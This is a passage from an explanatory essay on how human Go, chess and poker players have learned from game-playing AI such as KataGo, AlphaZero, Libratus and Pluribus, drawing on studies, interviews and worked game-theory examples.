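Combining the patterns well takes judgement, though. Morse says the real lesson of the engines was that a player can break off any pattern at any point if a move elsewhere is more valuable. To know when to stop, the player has to see what the pattern achieves and how the rest of the board changes its value. Existing game records could show whether professionals have learned this. Researchers could collect positions in which a popular pattern is half finished but KataGo rates the usual next move as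 bad because of stones in other corners. Players who had only memorized the pattern would usually make that move anyway. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Why play later in the game improved less

tuesdaybornwhale has a second argument, which is that professionals stopped improving where memory stops helping. On this account the gains end at about move 60. The blogger makes no more than five to ten real decisions before then in a typical tournament game, and the important ones come later. If players understood the moves they copied from engines, they ought to play better in the middle game too.

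The studies do not consistently show that the gains end at move 60. The 2021 study counted each player's moves separately, so the 50 moves it covered extend to about move 100 of the game. The 2023 study reports gains up to move 50 and covers nothing after move 60. Choi and colleagues extended their comparison of younger and older players to later moves. The younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. If every move counts equally, moves 31 to 180 contributed about a third of the total, at roughly 0.02 points each. Play after the opening may therefore have improved a little, at about a tenth of the rate for the first 30 moves.

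Memorization is one explanation for the difference. Another, from Shin, Kim and Kim, is that middle-game positions are complicated and rarely resemble one another, so players learn less from studying any one of them. Choi and colleagues think instead that players had the most to learn in the opening, where the board is nearly empty and they used to rely on convention. Their explanation fits poorly with the 2021 data, which show the largest gap between players and the engine between each player's 31st and 60th moves, so professionals also had plenty of room to improve in the middle game.

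Researchers measured quality by winning chances, which may also hide some progress. A small mistake changes these chances a lot in a close game but hardly at all once one side is far ahead. White receives bonus points for moving second, and on the blogger's computer, raising this bonus by a single point lifts White's chances on an empty board from 44% to 60%. If both players now play the opening better, more games will still be close in the middle, where a mistake of a given size lowers the winning chances more. Professionals could therefore be making smaller mistakes than in 2015 without narrowing the measured gap. Measuring mistakes in points, which KataGo can estimate, would avoid much of this problem.

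### More tension in the middle game

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for a change in playing style rather than an improvement in quality. They call a position tense when the fates of many groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another, so that one move can affect several at once. To measure this, they add a stone at a random point and use KataGo to see how the expected ownership of each group and area shifts. They repeat this several times, then draw strong links between groups and areas that shift together and lie close to each other. The position's tension is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of links, a number that grows when many strong links reinforce one another.

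They applied the measure to professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension was fairly steady until 2007, began to rise in about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled well above its earlier level. The middle game, where players can't rely on memorized moves for long, was also tenser from 2016 onwards than from 2000 to 2015. Opening strategies changed on a similar timeline. Earlier research that Cerioli and colleagues cite found that professionals' openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilized.

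The rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee, so AI can't easily explain all of it. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with the first versions of Crazy Stone and similar programs, but those programs were too weak to teach professionals much, and Choi and colleagues found no benefit from Crazy Stone even in 2015. The trend could also have started with a new generation of more combative players, or with a change in who reached the tournaments in the sample, which has only about 150 games for each four-year period.

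Tenser games are not necessarily better played. Beginners produce the tensest human games because they fight over every stone. In balanced positions, professionals' error rates still climb steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals may have learned to enter complicated positions without becoming much better at handling them. They may not have set out to seek complicated positions, since a new corner pattern that leaves more groups unsettled would by itself make the middle game tenser.

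### What players say about learning from engines

In interviews that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jin-seo says he has studied with engines since 2017. Players used to replay a game together and debate which move had been the mistake. Now an engine shows that a move cut the winning chances from 60% to 40%, and he finds the old discussions "almost meaningless". He defers to the engine on which move was wrong but still has to work out why. He says his new way of learning is to understand the engine's estimates for each move.

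In February 2026, MIT Technology Review published Michelle Kim's report from Seoul on Go a decade after AlphaGo. According to Fanatical Futurist (2026), which reposted the story, professionals can no longer compete without AI, and they try to copy its moves as closely as possible even when they don't understand the reasons for them. Live in the Future relays that Shin Jin-seo sits down with KataGo every morning, looks at the blue spot marking its recommended move, and rearranges the stones to understand the choice. He called this "almost like an ascetic practice". His moves match the engine's 37.5% of the time, while the average for professionals is 28.5%. A high match rate can't show whether he understands the reasons for a move, and the best player would probably match a strong engine more often than others even without studying it.

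Other passages from the report appear in a forum post by towforce (2026), in *Article*. One leading player said that AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension", and according to the report, neither she nor Shin Jin-seo understands all of its moves. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, said that he had learned Go as an art and that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art. His regret would remain even if players understood every move they copied, because the ideas would still not be their own.

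Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo in July 2026, with a two-stone head start, shows how memory and judgement work together. Lantz learned from Morse that KataGo's first move in the first game was so odd that Shin took it as an attempt to exploit him. He played too cautiously, then too aggressively, and lost. In the second game he steered into a famous corner sequence, so long and complicated that professionals still make mistakes in it. He got through it because he had memorized the right answers from KataGo. He also had to see that the sequence suited this game, since it would fill a large part of the board and leave KataGo less space to overcome his head start.

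Amateurs are the clearest examples of people who wrongly believe they have learned from AI. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale met an old acquaintance who had reached the top rank on a Go server. He explained in detail how he had used AI to improve, but his game records showed that he was consulting an engine in every game. The blogger thinks such players sincerely feel they are still choosing their moves and learning from them. *We will happily disempower ourselves* (Collins, 2026) quotes a similar account by Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, who taught at a Go school and is apparently the same writer. Students there seldom planned to cheat, but when they got stuck on a hard move, their eyes drifted to a second monitor where the engine was already running.

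Karlsson doubts that cheating is common enough to explain the professionals' improved results. But professionals study with the same kind of display, and a move can seem obvious once the engine has marked it. The blogger, who also practices with AI, reports having to resist the temptation to stop thinking whenever the AI is on. Players can guard against this by choosing a move and explaining their reasons for it before they look at the engine's choice.

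## How chess players took up engine ideas and AlphaZero's style

Chess players had strong engines about two decades before AlphaZero. At first they trained against these engines and used them to check calculations. From December 2017 they also studied AlphaZero's style of play, whose merits they often could not check by calculating.

### Chess computers as training partners

The first commercial chess computer, Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977. Soviet players could hardly get one until 1989, because Western countries restricted electronics exports and nobody in the Soviet Union made a competitive product. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used this delay to estimate how much the machines helped. They followed about 20,000 tournament players from 1970 to 2000 and compared the progress of Western and Soviet players.

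Soviet and Western players improved at similar rates before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and Soviet players caught up after 1989. Access to computers raised a player's Elo rating, which measures strength from game results, by about 11 points on average. Against a previously equal opponent, that lifts the expected score from 50% to 51.6%. The 11-point average includes Western players who never used a computer. If half of the Western players trained with one and the rest gained nothing, those who did gained about 22 points.

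The details suggest that computers caused Western and Soviet players to diverge, although there could be other reasons. Only players weaker than the best machine on the market benefited, and those with few chess events nearby benefited more. Early computers opened every game the same way when they had White, so people mostly practised playing White against them. Western players' moves improved more with White than with Black, although the difference was not statistically significant.

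Players with access to computers were worse at turning an opponent's blunder into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because a machine never gets tired or distracted, so people who train with it rarely see careless mistakes. But these players also entered fewer tournaments, so the reason may instead be that they had less practice against people.

### Engines that could overrule a master

By 2006, the best commercial chess engine was rated as highly as the best human has ever been. Over generations, masters had developed general principles, such as that a knight is badly placed on the edge of the board. Engines could look much further ahead, and according to The New Atlantis, an American magazine, they showed that many positions people had thought playable were lost. A player could often check such a verdict by following the engine's moves to the end, but she might learn nothing from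 them that she could use in the next position.

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, used a modern version of the engine Stockfish to grade 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021, taken from the games of each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 players over 65. The top players became more accurate from the mid-1990s until the early 2010s, and the juniors improved suddenly around 1999. Cheap personal computers, strong engines and the internet all arrived around that time, so the study can't separate their effects.

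Between 1995 and 2010, the share of the top players' moves that matched the engine's choice rose by only around 2%.

### What was new in AlphaZero's play

In December 2017, DeepMind released ten games from a 100-game match in which AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish without losing a game. In a longer match that followed, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six, according to *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's summary of the 2018 paper by Silver and colleagues. The program examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and used its neural network to choose which ones to examine.

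Players were more interested in how AlphaZero won. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan analysed thousands of its games for their book *Game Changer*, which came out in January 2019. They found that AlphaZero tried to keep its own pieces active and restrict its opponent's, and that it would give up pawns or pieces early for advantages that became useful only much later. Sadler said that older engines could play aimlessly in positions with no solution they could calculate, and that AlphaZero was at its best in such positions.

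AlphaZero also often advanced its rook's pawn, the one at the edge of the board, towards a castled king. Press and Golubev describe the usual aim as getting White's pawn to h6, beside the pawns that shelter Black's king. A pawn there rarely threatens anything immediately, but it takes away squares that the king may need twenty moves later, and it can cause trouble even after the players have exchanged queens.

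In *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, Nielsen (2019) goes through a game that shows the long-term sacrifices well. Peter Heine Nielsen led the team of analysts working for Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion.

AlphaZero played White and let Stockfish take a pawn on the sixth move. Stockfish pushed pawns on both sides of the board to protect its extra pawn and to chase away a bishop. These pushes left its king without good shelter, and the king stayed on its starting square until move 36.

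Players who are a pawn down usually feel pressed to attack before the opponent gets organised. AlphaZero, a pawn down against Stockfish, castled and slowly moved its pieces to better squares. It even let Stockfish advance a pawn to within two steps of becoming a queen. By move 28, Stockfish could do little but wait. If it had pushed a pawn to free its position, AlphaZero could have given up a rook for a bishop and broken through to the king.

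On move 35, AlphaZero opened the position with a pawn move of its own. Its queen won back the missing pawn two moves later, and it then captured several more, including the one that had nearly become a queen. Stockfish lost on move 57.

AlphaZero regained the pawn after about thirty moves. That is too far ahead for a person to calculate, so a human player could have justified the sacrifice only by a general judgement that the opponent's trapped king and cramped pieces were worth more than a pawn.

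### Restating the style in familiar terms

Elite players were using these ideas within about eighteen months, probably in part because Sadler and Regan could explain them with concepts players already had, such as king safety and mobility. DeepMind's team helped by running experiments to test Sadler and Regan's guesses about why AlphaZero played as it did. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero's network represented many human chess concepts, so the explanations may have been close to how the program worked.

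The book found that AlphaZero gave more weight to its king's freedom to move than older engines did. A player can apply this to a new position in seconds by counting the squares the king can move to. In a 2019 game against Levon Aronian, Carlsen reached a position in which White had always castled kingside, where the king looks safest. He castled queenside, where his king had four available squares to Black's two. Nielsen uses this count to explain why AlphaZero might have rated the move highly, but he doesn't say that Carlsen got the idea by counting. The game ended in a draw.

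Players may also have absorbed the style quickly because less of it was new than people thought. Doknjas (2022) notes in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* that advancing the rook's pawn is an old idea, which neural-network engines rate much more highly than earlier engines did. Players therefore had to reassess a plan they already knew, which is easier than learning an unfamiliar one.

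A pawn sacrifice that AlphaZero found in a training game is a good test of whether players need such explanations. DeepMind had made the program start with Black from a position it rated poorly, and it gave up a pawn on the tenth move. Nielsen first explains the sacrifice in general terms, saying that time and mobility mattered more than a pawn because the kings had castled on opposite sides. But that would also be true of many bad sacrifices. The evidence that this one works is a sequence of about eleven moves by each side, in which Black has to find a very surprising queen move. In the end, Nielsen says AlphaZero chose the sacrifice simply because it was Black's best option.

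Carlsen played it anyway in a deciding blitz game against Wesley So in June 2019. He had Black, so a draw would count as a win for him, and he drew.

Players can adopt a move without a general explanation if they remember the move and the right position arises. The explanation matters when they want to use the idea in other positions. Players could try the rook's pawn advance in any opening where the opponent castles behind a similar row of pawns, but this sacrifice is useful only in positions very like the original. This fits what Carlsen and his rivals did in 2019, though one example can't prove the rule.

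The common description of AlphaZero's style as aggressive is also incomplete. It is based largely on the first ten games that DeepMind chose to publish. With Black, the program tended to choose the Berlin Defence, which is known for being solid. Nielsen can see no reason for this except that the Berlin is a good opening. Someone who knew only AlphaZero's reputation for attacking would have predicted a different opening.

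Even with a good description, players didn't always see when an idea applied. *Game Changer*, which has a whole chapter on pushing the rook's pawn up against the opponent's king, came out a few months before a 2019 tournament in Shamkir. There, Shakhriyar Mamedyarov had a chance to do this against Carlsen but chose a more traditional plan. Neither the live commentators nor the players at the press conference mentioned the pawn move, which Nielsen thinks AlphaZero would probably have played. Two months later, Carlsen used the idea against Mamedyarov, whose bishop ended up stuck in the corner beside his king. Nielsen considers Mamedyarov's position strategically lost despite his extra pawn, but Mamedyarov drew the game.

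### Evidence that elite play changed

The clearest evidence comes from Carlsen, who said at a press conference in June 2019 that he had become "a very different player in terms of style". He credited AlphaZero, which he called his hero, and the young Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) cites a top player, possibly Carlsen, who said he had learned a great deal from neural-network engines and that some players had not benefited because they used them wrongly.

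There is less evidence from counts of how often players chose particular moves. Doknjas reports that one line against the Grünfeld, an opening where the rook's pawn attack works well, became much more popular from 2019, but he gives no figures. *Diversifying AI* (2023) cites a 2022 study by González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta for the claim that professionals changed their style after AlphaZero's games appeared.

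Nobody seems to have published a count of rook's pawn advances before and after 2018. When a player asked on a chess forum whether AlphaZero had made them more common, one reply said people had learned the idea from it, and another recalled a home chess program doing the same 20 years earlier. Public databases contain millions of games, so a researcher could settle this by counting how often the pawn reaches h6 against a castled king, by year and opening.

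Bilalić and colleagues found no improvement in top players' accuracy after neural-network engines appeared, and a decline in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because games were faster and players competed from home during the pandemic. Carlsen went 125 games without losing between 2018 and 2020, but his accuracy in 2018 and 2019, though among the best of his career, was slightly lower than in the early 2010s.

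This is very different from Go, where professionals' opening moves improved markedly once they had a superhuman engine to study. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that chess players had less to learn. The best chess engines were already about 200 rating points stronger than any person before AlphaZero appeared, whereas the best Go program had been far weaker than professionals.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of a change in style. If a sacrifice is as good as the quiet move a player would once have chosen, her score stays the same. If the sacrifice makes the game more complicated, both players will probably make more mistakes, and her accuracy may fall even if she wins more often. The study left out the first ten moves of each game, where new opening ideas would often appear.

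### Memorized openings and playing to win

Players memorize much of what they take from engines. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* reports that masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following sequences that engines have checked. In 2006, before AlphaZero, *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* put the usual number at about 15. Now both players can get the same evaluations from the same software, which makes it harder to surprise an opponent. In the 2018 world championship, Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve of their classical games.

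A player who has memorized an engine's moves without knowing their purpose may not know how to continue when the opponent plays something else. Carlsen's opponent Maxim Matlakov did this in 2019, when Carlsen used the opening from the game with AlphaZero's long pawn sacrifice. Matlakov could have returned to the position from that game by moving his queen back to its starting square, but he put it elsewhere, and Carlsen had to continue on his own.

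Carlsen kept to AlphaZero's approach and gave up more pawns for the initiative. According to Nielsen, Carlsen had the right plan on move 21 but carried it out with the wrong move, missing a much stronger bishop move. Black's position was then objectively fine, but Matlakov was short of time and made a mistake. Carlsen forgot to play a crushing move he had intended, but still won. He seems to have understood the principle of the sacrifice without being able to work out all the details, which was enough against a human opponent.

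No study appears to have measured how much worse players become when their preparation runs out. Researchers could grade the first few moves after each game leaves all known sequences. This would work better in chess than in Go, where a new position can still be a combination of memorized corner patterns. It would also help explain the rise in accuracy since the 1990s. Bilalić and colleagues measure accuracy from move 11, so if players now remember 20 moves, some of the improvement may come from memorization.

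Chess960 shuffles the pieces into one of 960 starting positions, which makes memorized openings nearly useless. But a player who understands why king mobility matters can still use that idea.

Professional players, though, prepare to win, and understanding a move is valuable to them only if it helps them do that. Nielsen says that both AlphaZero and Carlsen will do "what is required", whether that is sacrificing pieces or defending solidly. Top players also compete to have better tools. The Dutch grandmaster Anish Giri has said that they use cloud engines instead of the free ones available online.

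Competitors may have reason to adopt a strategy even if it is no better than the usual one. If an unfamiliar move is about as good as the familiar one, a player who studied it at home has an advantage over an opponent who must work out a reply during the game. Nielsen thinks it would be bold to call Carlsen's unusual castling against Aronian better than the normal move, but says it "leads to a far more complex battle". Elite players who take up an engine's idea may therefore be judging how hard it is for opponents to answer, rather than whether it is the best way to play.

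## How poker players learned from solvers

Go and chess players can judge a move from the position on the board, but the value of a poker bet depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards. Programs called solvers compute how often she should make that bet with each hand, and some of their answers looked reckless or pointless to professionals.

### Strategies made of probabilities

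In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear on the table in stages. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the latest bet) or raise (increase it). In no-limit games, she can bet everything she has. The pot, which is all the money bet, goes to the player with the best hand, or to the last player left if everyone else folds. Players measure results in multiples of the big blind, the larger of two compulsory bets that start each hand.

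If a player bets only with the best possible hand, her opponents will learn to fold whenever she bets, and if she bluffs every time, they will learn to call. Brown and Sandholm (2017) write that the value of an action depends on the probability of playing it. A poker strategy therefore assigns a probability to each possible action, for every hand in every situation.

The result of one hand is almost no evidence of how good a strategy is. In 2015, a program called Claudico lost to four professionals by about 0.09 big blinds a hand. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the loss was only on the edge of statistical significance after 80,000 hands. That implies luck typically moved the result of a single hand by about 13 big blinds, more than 100 times the professionals' average advantage.

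Game theory offers a way to judge the strategy itself. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only her own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each option a third of the time. Two-player poker, like rock-paper-scissors, is zero-sum, meaning one player wins what the other loses. In such games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever her opponent does, as long as the players take turns in the better seat.

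A strategy's exploitability is the most an ideal opponent could win against it on average, beyond what she would win against an equilibrium strategy. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25 points a game, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter.

A strong poker program can still be very exploitable. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* reports that an opponent designed to exploit Hyperborean, a strong program from 2014, won up to 4.7 big blinds a hand against it. A player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75.

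### Learning from regret

Programs usually approach an equilibrium through counterfactual regret minimization. The program begins by playing at random against a copy of itself. After each practice hand, it calculates how much better or worse each alternative action would have done. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret, and then chooses actions with higher regret more often.

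Suppose a program learning rock-paper-scissors plays rock against paper and loses a point. Paper would have scored one point better and scissors two points better, and these differences are the program's regrets. In a common version of the method, the program chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so it now plays scissors two-thirds of the time and paper one-third. When its opponent learns to answer with rock, the program starts to play paper more often. Its current strategy may keep changing, but its average over all rounds approaches one-third each of rock, paper and scissors. In any two-player zero-sum game, the average approaches an equilibrium.

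Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for a program to examine, so programs treat similar hands as identical and consider only some bet sizes.

### Why a very large bet can make sense

Suppose two players reach the last betting round with 1 unit in the pot. The bettor holds either a hand that is certain to win or a worthless one. Her opponent's hand beats only the worthless one. The bettor can bet *b* units, and the opponent can call or fold.

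Let *q* be the share of bets that are bluffs. An opponent who calls wins 1 + *b* against a bluff and loses *b* against a winning hand, while folding earns nothing. Calling and folding are equally good when

*q*(1 + *b*) = (1 − *q*)*b*, so *q* = *b*/(1 + 2*b*).

If the bettor bluffs less than this, the opponent should always fold, and if she bluffs more, the opponent should always call.

Now let *c* be how often the opponent calls. A bluff wins 1 if the opponent folds and loses *b* if she calls, so it breaks even when

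1 − *c* = *cb*, so *c* = 1/(1 + *b*).

A player with a winning hand always collects the pot, plus the bet when the opponent calls, for an average of 1 + *b*/(1 + *b*).

| Bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the opponent calls | Average won by a winning hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| The pot | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.50 |
| Twice the pot | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1.67 |

A winning hand earns more on average with a larger bet, even though the opponent calls less often. If half of the bettor's hands are winners, she wins an average of 0.75 times the pot with pot-sized bets and 0.83 times the pot with bets of twice the pot.

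The bettor has to get the mixture right, though. If she bets twice the pot with only her winning hands, the opponent folds every time. If she does it with all her hands, the opponent calls every time. She averages 0.5 in both cases, so either mistake costs her a third of the pot. The example also assumes that the opponent never holds the best hand. If the opponent sometimes does, a very large bet can lose a lot of money, so such bets suit only some situations.

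### Libratus

In January 2017, a program called Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit hold'em against four specialists: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, it won an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand and beat each of the four. Luck is a very unlikely explanation for the result (*p* = 0.0002).

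Libratus mostly followed an approximate equilibrium instead of trying to exploit its opponents' mistakes. It used a precomputed strategy for the early betting rounds, then computed a more detailed one during each hand. Overnight, it worked out better replies to bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that its strategy covered poorly. The professionals also studied at night. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Brown recalls giving them a daily record of the cards Libratus had held in every hand, but they still lost.

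GeekWire (2017) quotes Les on Libratus betting $19,000 into a pot of about $2,000. If that situation had been like the last-round example, 47.5% of such bets should have been bluffs, and the opponent should have called less than one time in ten. Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, said people typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus bet anywhere from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot.

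Brown says top players had long ignored very large bets because bad players made them for no reason. After the match, the professionals said they would make such bets more often. They were less hopeful about copying the rest of Libratus's play. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* quotes a Reddit interview in which Kim said people usually use one or two bet sizes, but Libratus mixed perhaps 10 or 15, sometimes in situations where he had thought they made no sense. He called this "way too complicated for a human" to do correctly.

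Libratus was far from unbeatable. Brown told Pempus, a reporter for Card Player magazine, that an improved program could in theory beat it by as much as 0.5 big blinds a hand, more than three times Libratus's margin over the professionals.

### Pluribus

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm developed with Facebook, plays six-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm reported two experiments in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). In the first, Pluribus played 10,000 hands, each day against five players from a pool of 13 professionals. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds a hand, with a standard error of 0.025 (*p* = 0.028). In the second, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 0.032 big blinds a hand, with a standard error of 0.015 (*p* = 0.014).

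These figures include a correction for luck. If Pluribus received strong cards, for example, the researchers subtracted what such cards are worth on average. *Playing the Player* (2025), which disputes that poker is solved, points out that Pluribus lost chips in the first experiment before this correction. But the correction favours neither side on average, and Facebook AI (2019) estimates that it reduces the number of hands needed about tenfold. Without the correction, the standard error would have been about 0.08, larger than the advantage the researchers were trying to measure.

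Even after the correction, the first result is not overwhelming, because the tests were one-sided and a two-sided 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.097. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player of this form of poker, later played 5,000 hands against five copies of the AI. He lost 0.005 big blinds a hand with a standard error of 0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from a draw.

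Pluribus learned without any human games, so its agreement with professionals is independent support for their ideas. During training, it tried entering hands by just calling the big blind, but it gradually reached the same conclusion as professionals and stopped doing this except from the small blind, where the player has already put in half that amount.

Pluribus made "donk bets" far more often than professionals did. A player makes a donk bet by calling an opponent's bet in one round and then betting first in the next. Professionals usually considered this a mistake and let the previous aggressor act. A donk bet might sometimes work because a new shared card may help the caller's likely hands more than the aggressor's, but that doesn't establish how often to make one. Michael Gagliano, one of the professionals, said he had seen "several plays that humans simply are not making at all",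 especially in bet sizes.

### How players study with solvers

Players call equilibrium play GTO, for "game theory optimal". For a given situation, a solver shows how often to bet, call or fold with each possible hand, and what each action is worth. *GTO Wizard Review 2026* (Pitt and Robinson, 2026) describes a popular commercial solver that also quizzes players and analyses hands they have played. Solvers have become much faster. After changing one detail of a tournament situation, players used to wait about 30 minutes for a new solution and now wait seconds, according to *More Powerful Than Ever* (Pitt, 2026).

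Nobody could memorize all of the solvers' answers. Brown and Sandholm count about 55 million combinations of private and shared cards in the third betting round and 2.4 billion in the fourth, without counting the different bets that could have come earlier.

Players therefore simplify by using one or two bet sizes instead of ten, which lowers their expected winnings. In the last-round example, a player who never bets more than the pot gives up 0.08 units compared with one who can bet twice the pot. Players can estimate such losses with a function called nodelocking, which fixes part of a strategy and makes the solver work out the best response to it. Pitt (2026), in *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver*, says nodelocking is usually used to model and exploit opponents' mistakes, but players can also enter their own rules of thumb.

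Finding good rules is harder because a solver's table doesn't show why two similar hands are played differently. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, tried to extract rules automatically from more than 250 million solver decisions. Their program sorts situations by a few features, such as a hand's expected winnings from a bet. It then finds pairs of hands that are played differently despite the same shared cards and betting, and reports what distinguishes them.

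The researchers gave these rules to language models and asked them to predict the solver's probabilities for new hands. The models' average error fell by about half, and they identified the most frequent action 76.1% of the time, up from 57.2%. Nobody has shown that the rules help people, and many of the features come from the solver's calculations, which a player doesn't have at the table.

### How closely people match the computers

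The best published comparison is for a simpler game, two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta computed a strategy for it, called Cepheus, that even a perfect opponent could beat by less than one big blind per 1,000 hands. Newall (2018), in *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved*, compared Cepheus's first decision with the play of Matt Hawrilenko, a leading professional, in a 2008 match.

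Hawrilenko simply raised with every hand above a certain strength and folded the rest. If his opponent reraised, he always called. This strategy reflects two principles that poker theorists had already worked out: raising is usually better than calling, and playing many hands the same way hides information.

| | Hawrilenko, 2008 | Cepheus, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises at first | 86.8% | 82.54% |
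| Calls at first | 0% | 0.06% |
| Folds at first | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| Calls a second raise | 100% | More than 99% |

Hawrilenko's figures come from about 1,000 hands, so the four-point difference in raising is probably not due to chance. Still, he had come close to the equilibrium seven years before anyone computed it. One of the Alberta researchers thought Cepheus's rare departures from the simple rule were probably noise in the calculation. If so, a player would learn nothing by looking for a reason behind them.

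This was an unusually simple decision, and one expert's play from before solvers can't show what players learned from them. Brown says that very large bets have become much more popular at high stakes, but he gives no figures. Researchers have studied professional Go players' openings, but no one appears to have published a similar count of very large bets or donk bets before and after 2017. Online poker sites presumably have the records to make one.

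Journalists sometimes check famous hands with a solver. *Did Players At The 2015 WSOP Main Event Final Table Play Anything* (Robinson, 2026) does this for one hand from that tournament. A single hand can reveal an action that a solver would never choose, but not whether a player chooses each action at the right frequency. If a player calls 37% of the time in a given situation, an observer would need to see her in it about 360 times to estimate that rate to within five percentage points.

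People also find it hard to choose at random. Elias thought Pluribus's main strength was that it mixed its actions. He said professionals try to do the same, but most can't do it consistently and "in a perfectly random way".

### Understanding the principle without the details

Suppose a solver calls a pot-sized bet with one hand 37% of the time. A player may understand why she has to call with some of her middling hands but not why she should call with this one 37% of the time. In equilibrium, calling and folding must be equally good with this hand, or the solver would always choose the better one, so comparing the two doesn't explain the figure.

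There may be no deeper reason for the exact percentage a solver gives for a hand. In the last-round example, suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold either of two equally strong middling hands. Against a pot-sized bet, she has to call half the time overall. She could call half the time with each hand, or always with one and never with the other. A solver might also print 37% for one hand and 63% for the other. All three strategies are equally good, because only the total affects whether the bettor can profit from bluffing.

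The details of a hand usually matter a little. If a player holds a card that her opponent would need for a winning hand, the opponent is more likely to be bluffing, so her hand is better to call with. But the effect on the solver's figures also depends on every other hand either player could hold, which is too much for anyone to follow at the table.

People can check a whole strategy without explaining each figure in it. If the game is small enough, a computer can calculate the best possible reply to a finished strategy and how much that reply wins. For Cepheus, this guarantees a limit on how much any opponent can win on average, including opponents nobody has ever met. KataGo's record of wins could not provide such a guarantee. For no-limit games, solvers can usually calculate this limit only for a simplified version with fewer bet sizes.

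The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average is exact only for two-player zero-sum games. With more players, there may be many equilibria, and players who each follow a different one may not be in equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm give the example of several people who each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each person picks a point from a different even spacing, two of them may end up side by side. The evidence that Pluribus plays well is therefore its results against professionals. Even two-player poker isn't zero-sum between the players when a casino takes a share of each pot.

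An equilibrium strategy also may not win as much as possible from weak players. If an opponent calls pot-sized bets only 30% of the time instead of half, each bluff earns an average of 0.4 units, and the bettor should bluff with all her worthless hands. A player who has only memorized that a third of her bets should be bluffs will miss this opportunity, but one who understands why will see it and know to stop when the opponent starts calling more often.
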